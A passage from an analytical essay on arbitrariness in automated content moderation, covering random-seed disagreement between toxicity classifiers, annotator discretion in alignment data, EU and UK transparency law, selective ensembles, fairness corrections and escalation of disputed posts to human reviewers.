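Creel and Hellman allow exceptions, and one may cover moderation. An employer who announces criteria and then ignores them may wrong applicants who relied on the announcement. A user who followed a platform's published rules has a similar complaint if a classifier removes the post. But the wrong is then a broken promise, and the platform breaks no promise by removing a post that did violate its rules. This exception therefore doesn't support the claim that arbitrary moderation violates human rights whether or not the post broke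 the rules.

Creel and Hellman argue that arbitrariness becomes a moral problem when the same exclusion follows a person across many settings. They report that over a third of Fortune 100 companies use the same automated candidate screener, HireVue. If such a tool misjudges an applicant, that person may be shut out of much of the job market. Different tools trained on the same data can have the same effect. Exclusion on this scale needs a justification, which an arbitrary tool lacks. Even a tool with a rational basis may not have sufficient justification if the harm is great enough.

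Disagreement between seeds can protect people from this kind of exclusion. If each platform trained its own classifier, a post removed because of one platform's seed might be accepted on another. The danger is greatest when many platforms use the same vendor's model, so that one seed affects them all, or when separately trained models make the same mistakes. In the ToxiGen experiment, most of a typical model's errors were shared with other models, and measures of arbitrariness don't count shared errors. Losing one comment is a much smaller setback than being unable to find work, though losing an account on every major platform could be serious.

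As a remedy, Creel and Hellman propose keeping a set of classifiers that perform about equally well and picking one at random for each decision. In their example, ten of 1,000 job applicants are qualified. One classifier misses only Juan and another misses only Alice. If every employer uses the first classifier, Juan never makes a shortlist. If they pick at random, both applicants sometimes make one, with little or no loss to the employers.

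On a single platform, this remedy would make moderation literally random, like the rulings of the coin-flipping judge. Take an abusive post that 30 of 35 classifiers would label toxic. One fixed classifier would treat every upload of the post the same way, but random selection would give each upload a one-in-seven chance of staying up. Two users who posted the same words could get different verdicts, and a persistent abuser would need about seven attempts on average to get the post through.

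The remedy therefore doesn't fit the 2024 argument. Gomez and colleagues object to randomness itself and suggest that developers use majority votes among models, which reduce the influence of any one seed. Creel and Hellman object when the same people lose everywhere, and accept randomness as a way to spread the losses. The two positions are compatible if different platforms use different classifiers and each applies its own consistently. A user would then get a stable verdict on each platform, but not necessarily the same verdict on all of them.

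### Chance and judgment

Gomez and colleagues concede that the same 34% would not violate free expression or fair procedure if the models' disagreements had clear and explainable grounds. The legal system allows two judges to interpret a law differently. But it is difficult to tell this kind of disagreement from chance.

*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025), by Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues including Calmon, Machado and Monteiro Paes, examines the data that developers use to make language models helpful and safe. Annotators, who may be people or other models, compare two responses to a prompt and choose the better one. The paper calls their latitude in applying principles to these choices "alignment discretion".

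For each pair of responses, they ask which one each principle favours. If at least one principle favours a response and none favours the other, the principles are in consensus and leave no room for discretion. If principles favour different responses, the annotator has to decide which principle matters more. For example, a principle of being helpful might favour "Take an aspirin", while a principle of referring people to experts favours "See a doctor". If no principle favours either response, the annotator's choice is unconstrained.

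Buyl and colleagues call a choice arbitrary when it contradicts a consensus:

Discretion arbitrariness = (choices that contradict a consensus) / (all choices made where there is a consensus)

The measure excludes choices in which the annotator has no preference. For human annotators, the result was 28.9% on the harmlessness part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset and 14.4% on Peking University's PKU-SafeRLHF dataset. Principles conflicted in only about 15% to 20% of pairs.

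These percentages depend on who interprets the principles. The team used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, as an "oracle" to decide which response each principle favoured. GPT-4o's own arbitrariness was below 1%, which Buyl and colleagues attribute to its agreement with itself. They also acknowledge that applying even one principle, such as "reject cruelty", can take judgment. The 21 principles came from a separate project, because neither dataset includes a complete list of the principles behind it. The 28.9% does not measure how often people choose at random, because an annotator who contradicted the consensus may have been careless, but may also have followed an unlisted principle or understood one differently from GPT-4o.

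The 2025 measure also captures something different from the 2024 one. If 35 classifiers all contradict a clear rule, the 2024 measure finds no arbitrariness because they agree, but the 2025 measure would count every one of their verdicts as arbitrary. If they split on a post where two rules conflict, the 2024 measure counts the post as arbitrary, while the 2025 measure treats it as a case for discretion.

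Buyl and colleagues cite the jurist Aharon Barak's view that the rule of law requires some discretion, but add that courts have developed ways to control it. Precedents build up slowly, and other courts can review and correct them. By contrast, an annotator choosing between two responses records no reasons, and a model trained on such choices can repeat them across millions of conversations.

The same distinction applies to moderation. Suppose a platform bans threats but makes an exception for news reporting, and a journalist quotes a threat. One moderator might remove the post under the ban while another keeps it under the exception, and each could defend the decision. Majumdar and colleagues found disagreements between language models on Bluesky posts that look similar, since the models tended to cite different rules. Two classifiers that differ only in their random seeds might also disagree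 about the journalist's post, but the conflict between the rules would explain only why the case is hard, not why each classifier produced the result it did.

Another measure in the 2025 paper could help separate the two. It records how often an annotator favors one principle over another when they conflict. Applied to classifiers trained with different seeds, it would show whether they all gave news reporting about the same weight against the ban on threats. If they did, their remaining disagreements would be about particular posts. But if the weight changed with the seed, the platform would be leaving to chance a policy question that it should have decided. Buyl and colleagues compared human annotators with several kinds of model, but they did not vary the seed.

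## What platforms could measure, report and change

Gomez and colleagues want platforms to publish measurements of arbitrariness alongside their classifiers' accuracy. Two platforms could both report 95% accuracy even if retraining their classifiers with a new random seed would change 1% of verdicts on one platform and 8% on the other.

### How a platform would measure arbitrariness

An auditor cannot detect arbitrariness by examining a single classifier, because even with access to every weight in the deployed model, the auditor would see only one decision per post.

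A platform that trained its own classifier could retrain it with different random seeds and compare how the resulting models classify a sample of recent posts. Its published report should state how many models it compared, because using only a few would make the arbitrariness figure misleadingly low. The average rate of disagreement between pairs of models doesn't fall simply because the platform trains fewer of them.

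Gomez and colleagues also want developers to measure how arbitrariness differs between parts of the population. They break down their results by the group a text targets, and this kind of breakdown needs large samples. On the ToxiGen test set, their arbitrariness figure of 28.6% has a margin of error of 3.2 percentage points. To reduce that margin to one point, a platform would need about 8,000 posts about each group. It would also have to identify the group each post concerned, whereas the research datasets already included those labels.

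The computing time is short for classifiers of this size. Judging by the 60 runs the team used to tune its settings, a ToxiGen run took about 1 hour 20 minutes on an A100, a data-centre chip. A Jigsaw run took about 3 hours 15 minutes.

| Model family | Runs | Time per run | Total chip time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen | 40 | 1 h 20 min | 53 hours |
| Jigsaw | 20 | 3 h 15 min | 65 hours |
| Both | 60 | | 118 hours |

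One chip could finish both sets in five days, for under $500 if it rented for $4 an hour. A platform with more training data would pay more. The Jigsaw runs used 100,000 of about 2.2 million available comments. If training time grew in proportion, 20 runs on the full collection would take about 1,450 hours and cost about $5,800, which is still a small amount for a large company.

Classifiers can agree and still be wrong, so a useful report would include the rate of arbitrary decisions along with the share of toxic posts missed and the share of harmless posts wrongly flagged.

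### What the law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act comes closest to the proposal. Since 17 February 2024, online services have had to report on their moderation at least once a year, and the European Commission expects the reports to include the accuracy and error rate of automated systems. Article 15(1)(e), available in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, also requires a description of the automated tools and their precise purposes, but not a comparison with equally accurate models. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) later set standard templates for the reports.

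*Operationalizing content moderation “accuracy” in the Digital Services Act* (Wei, Zufall and Jia, 2023) points out that the law doesn't define accuracy. The law also doesn't specify which posts a platform should test or whose judgment counts as correct. Accuracy ordinarily means the share of correct verdicts, which is a poor measure when harmful posts are rare. Majumdar and colleagues judged 2.7% of their random Bluesky posts unsafe, so a classifier that approved every post in that sample would be 97.3% accurate.

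A platform can measure arbitrariness by counting how often its models classify the same post differently. It doesn't have to decide which model is right, so it doesn't need people to label the test posts, but it still has to choose which posts to test.

Article 15 also requires platforms to publish figures on complaints and on how many decisions they reversed. The DSA Observatory's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* uses Meta's figures to show how the number and success rate of appeals can help reveal excessive removals. A successful appeal shows that the classifier made a mistake, but not whether another seed would have avoided it. Researchers at HIIG, a Berlin internet research institute, say that platforms often publish figures on decisions, complaints and automatic deletions without connecting them, which makes the figures hard to interpret.

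Outsiders also need a way to check the numbers. Zornetta (2026) notes that critics have long seen transparency reports as public relations, and calls the independent audits under Article 37 one of the Act's most significant innovations. An auditor with access to a platform's training data and code could repeat the retraining test, or at least check the platform's own runs.

In the United Kingdom, section 22 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* requires services to have "particular regard" to users' freedom of expression when they choose safety measures. The law firm Taylor Wessing explains that Category 1 services, a class meant for the largest platforms, must also assess how their measures affect free expression and privacy, and publish the results. Gomez and colleagues list section 22 among laws that call for figures such as accuracy and error, but the section requires an impact assessment without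 specifying which statistics it must contain. Platforms can therefore choose whether to include arbitrariness in that assessment.

Brazil's election-court rules mainly concern removing content. Besides the 2022 removal deadlines of one to three hours, Gomez and colleagues cite a 2024 resolution that requires platforms to remove AI-manipulated disinformation immediately during elections. They also cite two bills, one on AI and one on platforms, that would require assessment reports but were still under discussion in 2024.

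The team worries that such short deadlines push companies towards automation, since human moderators can't read every possible copy of a banned post within an hour. This is plausible, but the paper offers no data on it. If the team is right, a state can increase arbitrary removals just by setting short deadlines, even if its law doesn't mention algorithms. A law that demands both speed and human review may also be impossible to follow at scale.

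### Voting among models

Gomez and colleagues suggest majority voting as a starting point for reducing arbitrariness. A platform would train several classifiers with different seeds, run all of them on each post and use the more common label.

A majority vote among models helps most when the split is lopsided. On disputed texts in the ToxiGen family, the average split is 86% to 14%. Suppose 86% of all the models that training could produce would label a post toxic and 14% would label it harmless. A single new model then has a 14% chance of labeling it harmless, while a vote of 11 new models has about a 0.2% chance. But if the split is 51 to 49, a vote of 11 is nearly as unpredictable as one model.

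*Selective ensembles* address these close cases by declining to decide them. Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, set out the procedure:

1. Train n models with independently chosen seeds.
2. Collect each model's label for the case and count the votes.
3. Calculate how likely a split at least this uneven would be if every model had flipped a fair coin.
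4. If that probability is no higher than a chosen limit α, return the majority label. Otherwise abstain.

The procedure guarantees that, on any case, the probability of the ensemble returning a label other than the one most possible models would give is at most α. With α at 5%, an ensemble of five models can never return a label, because five models choosing by coin flip would all agree 6.25% of the time. Larger ensembles can return a label even when some models disagree.

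| Models | Smallest majority that gives a verdict | Abstention on six datasets | Abstention on German Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | none | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 9 to 1 | 2.6% to 5.9% | 29.1% |
| 15 | 12 to 3 | 1.8% to 4.2% | 20.5% |
| 20 | 15 to 5 | 1.4% to 3.6% | 16.5% |

The seven datasets cover credit, income, medicine and images of clothing. Among 24 single models trained with different random seeds, at least two disagreed on 57% of cases in German Credit, a small dataset of loan applicants, and on 4% to 10% of cases in the others. Among ensembles of ten or more models, no two gave opposite predictions. One ensemble might still abstain where another made a prediction, so chance can affect which cases go undecided.

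Black and colleagues did not test their method on text, but the published ToxiGen figures allow a rough estimate. With 35 models, a majority of 24 to 11 is enough for the ensemble to give a verdict. Given 34.2% arbitrariness and 8.4% pairwise disagreement, it would abstain on at most about 16% of texts, and possibly on none, depending on how many of the split votes were close. On a platform that classified a million posts a day, abstaining on 1% would leave 10,000 posts undecided, and abstaining on 16% would leave 160,000. The platform would also have to run every model on every post, which could soon cost more than training the models.

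A majority vote makes verdicts more stable but not necessarily more accurate. In the earlier example of five models and ten posts, a vote would correct D's mistake on post 8 and E's on post 9 but repeat the mistake A, B and C share on post 10. It would get nine posts right, the same as each model alone.

A vote also doesn't give a reason for the verdict, because models can agree on a label while relying on different features of the case. Black and colleagues show mathematically that two models can give the same label to every input, yet respond in completely different ways to small changes in almost every input. In practice, credit models of similar accuracy agreed on average on fewer than two of the five features that mattered most to a decision. Averaging the features' importance scores across an ensemble made them more consistent, but a list of influential words still wouldn't tell a user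 which rule a post broke. If the objection to arbitrary moderation is that nobody can explain or challenge the decision, a vote of 20 classifiers does little to address it.

### Fairness corrections can increase arbitrariness

Work from Calmon's group suggests that reducing bias in a platform's decisions may make them more arbitrary. In *Arbitrariness Lies Beyond the Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, Long, Hsu and colleagues (2023) trained ten models with different random seeds, then applied established methods for reducing gaps in error rates between groups.

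On one dataset, from Brazil's college entrance exam, the corrections cut the average gap between racial groups from 0.28 to 0.04, while accuracy fell only from 67% to 66%. That was a success by the usual standards, but with two of the methods, the models' scores for the more disputed half of the students varied much more from seed to seed than before. In a similar test on American high-school students, predictions for about half the students stayed consistent after correction, while those for 20% became comparable to a coin flip.

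The paper shows how this can happen with a simple classifier that accepts everyone above a cut-off on a single score. The most accurate cut-off is 0, but it produces a gap of 0.15 between two groups. If the developer allows a gap of at most 0.10, the best remaining options are two equally accurate cut-offs, one on each side of 0. Anyone who scores between them is accepted or rejected depending on which one the developer picks.

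Not every correction had this effect, and one method produced models that agreed on 90% of cases. Long and colleagues also found that averaging the scores of several corrected models reduced the extra variation. Averaging 30 models on the Brazilian data and 17 on the American data brought it back to the level of the uncorrected models. The averaged models remained fair in these tests, though the team could not prove that they always would.

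These experiments used exam and census data, so the size of the effect on toxicity classifiers is unknown. Even so, a platform that retrains its classifier to stop it from flagging a dialect should measure arbitrariness again afterwards, because better fairness and accuracy figures won't reveal an increase.

### Sending disputed posts to people

When an ensemble of models abstains, a person has to make the moderation decision. Gomez and colleagues recommend human review for certain subjects, groups or types of harm. Disagreement between models could also trigger it.

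Wawer and Chudziak argue in *Knowing When to Escalate* (2026) that how models disagree matters as well as how much. They gave one language model five prompts, each emphasising a different concern: harm, context, community norms, free expression or law. Each resulting "agent" decided whether to keep or remove a comment and wrote a justification. The researchers then measured how similar the justifications were. They were most interested in comments on which the agents gave similar justifications but reached different decisions, since this might indicate a conflict of values.

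They tested the method on 1,000 comments from Measuring Hate Speech, trying to identify the quarter on which human annotators disagreed most. The method achieved an F1 score of 0.59, against 0.51 for a simpler method that used only how much the justifications differed and 0.50 for one that used only the votes. On 762 comments, fewer than four of the five agents agreed, which is far too many comments to send to reviewers. The agents gave similar justifications but different decisions on only 127, and these had the highest average disagreement among human annotators.

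The advantage disappeared when all five agents received the same prompt and differed only in the seed used to generate their answers. The F1 score fell to 0.50, slightly below that of the simpler method. This seed affects word choice, not training, but the result suggests that comparing justifications helps only when the models represent different points of view. Toxicity classifiers don't write justifications, so a platform that compared them across training seeds would have only their scores and votes to compare.

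One result also casts doubt on the method's logic. Wawer and Chudziak treat agents agreeing for similar reasons as the safest case for automation, but human annotators disagreed more on those comments than on comments where the agents agreed for different reasons. Only 41 comments fell into the first group, so the result may be due to chance. The researchers acknowledge that annotators may disagree because of carelessness or missing context, and that they have not tested the method with professional moderators.

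Human review works best on posts for which classifiers give conflicting results but people agree. Gomez and colleagues found texts like this, on which competent reviewers would probably give the same answer. If people also disagree about a post, sending it to a single reviewer still leaves the decision to chance, because it depends on who is on duty instead of on the model's random seed.

*The Gray Area* suggests that this is a common problem. In five years of records from 24 Reddit communities, 13.5% of 4.3 million moderation actions were in cases where at least two moderators, human or automated, made conflicting decisions. Disagreement could be more common than this, because a case counted as disputed only if a second moderator acted. The communities may not be typical, since they had chosen to publish their records and many were political.

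The same records give platforms a strong reason to check automated removals. In 87% of disputed cases, a bot acted first and a human acted last, and in most of those the human restored what the bot had removed. Many of the bots used crude keyword filters. One removed a self-described "europoor's" joke about body fat because its filter treated that word as racist. A trained classifier might avoid that mistake, so the 87% figure is weak evidence of how often people would overrule one.

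Language models were not much help with the cases that divided human moderators. The best model tested, a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama, scored 0.61 on cases that humans had handled without dispute and 0.51 on disputes between humans, where guessing would score about 0.5. Newer models may do better, but the text of a comment often doesn't contain the information needed to settle such a dispute. These scores are compatible with Wawer and Chudziak's results, because a model can detect that a comment is contentious without being able to predict what a community would decide.

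The Reddit researchers propose sending ambiguous cases to several moderators or to more experienced ones. When one human moderator reversed another's decision, the one who reversed it had on average 51 days more experience. This difference is modest and may reflect authority as much as better judgment.

Human reviewers don't always give reasons for their decisions either. Only about 594,000 of the 3.7 million comments in the records, or 16%, had an interpretable reason for the decision. A platform that wants human review to make its moderation more accountable would have to require reviewers to record the rule they applied.

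### Models made elsewhere

Members of the team also made appeal and human review central to a 2024 policy brief for T20 Brasil, the group of think tanks that advised the G20 during Brazil's presidency. They warn that a few companies in rich countries build most advanced AI models, which then make decisions about people whose languages, laws and values had little influence on the models' design. Like Creel and Hellman, they are concerned about many organisations relying on the same model. They recommend risk assessments before release, measures of arbitrariness alongside accuracy, selective ensembles, and systematic ways to appeal.

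The brief acknowledges that these safeguards have drawbacks. Human oversight may not be feasible for systems that process huge amounts of data in real time. Too much regulation could discourage innovation, and companies that operate in many countries would have to comply with different rules in each. The brief doesn't estimate how large these drawbacks are or explain which safeguards should come first if a country can't adopt them all.

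The brief's argument about poorer countries also goes further than the moderation experiments, which used only English texts. The experiments show that changing the random seed can change verdicts, but not that it changes more of them in Portuguese or Swahili. The brief also proposes combining models trained in different countries. A majority vote is a sensible way to cancel out differences between seeds, but these models might disagree because their countries have different laws or customs. The vote would then impose the most common view on everyone else.

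Dependence on outside suppliers also limits who can measure arbitrariness. To repeat Gomez and colleagues' test, a researcher needs the model's design, its starting weights and its training data. Companies that sell access to closed models usually provide none of these, so a platform that rents such a model can't run the test either, and an auditor can't get the training data from the platform. Even with all three, training a large model just once can cost millions of dollars.

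Outsiders can compare prompts or vendors, but only the vendor could test whether a different training run would have produced a different decision. It could retrain just the final stage of the model, which costs far less than retraining the whole model, and publish how many moderation decisions changed. None of the EU or UK provisions that Gomez and colleagues cite requires the vendor to do this.
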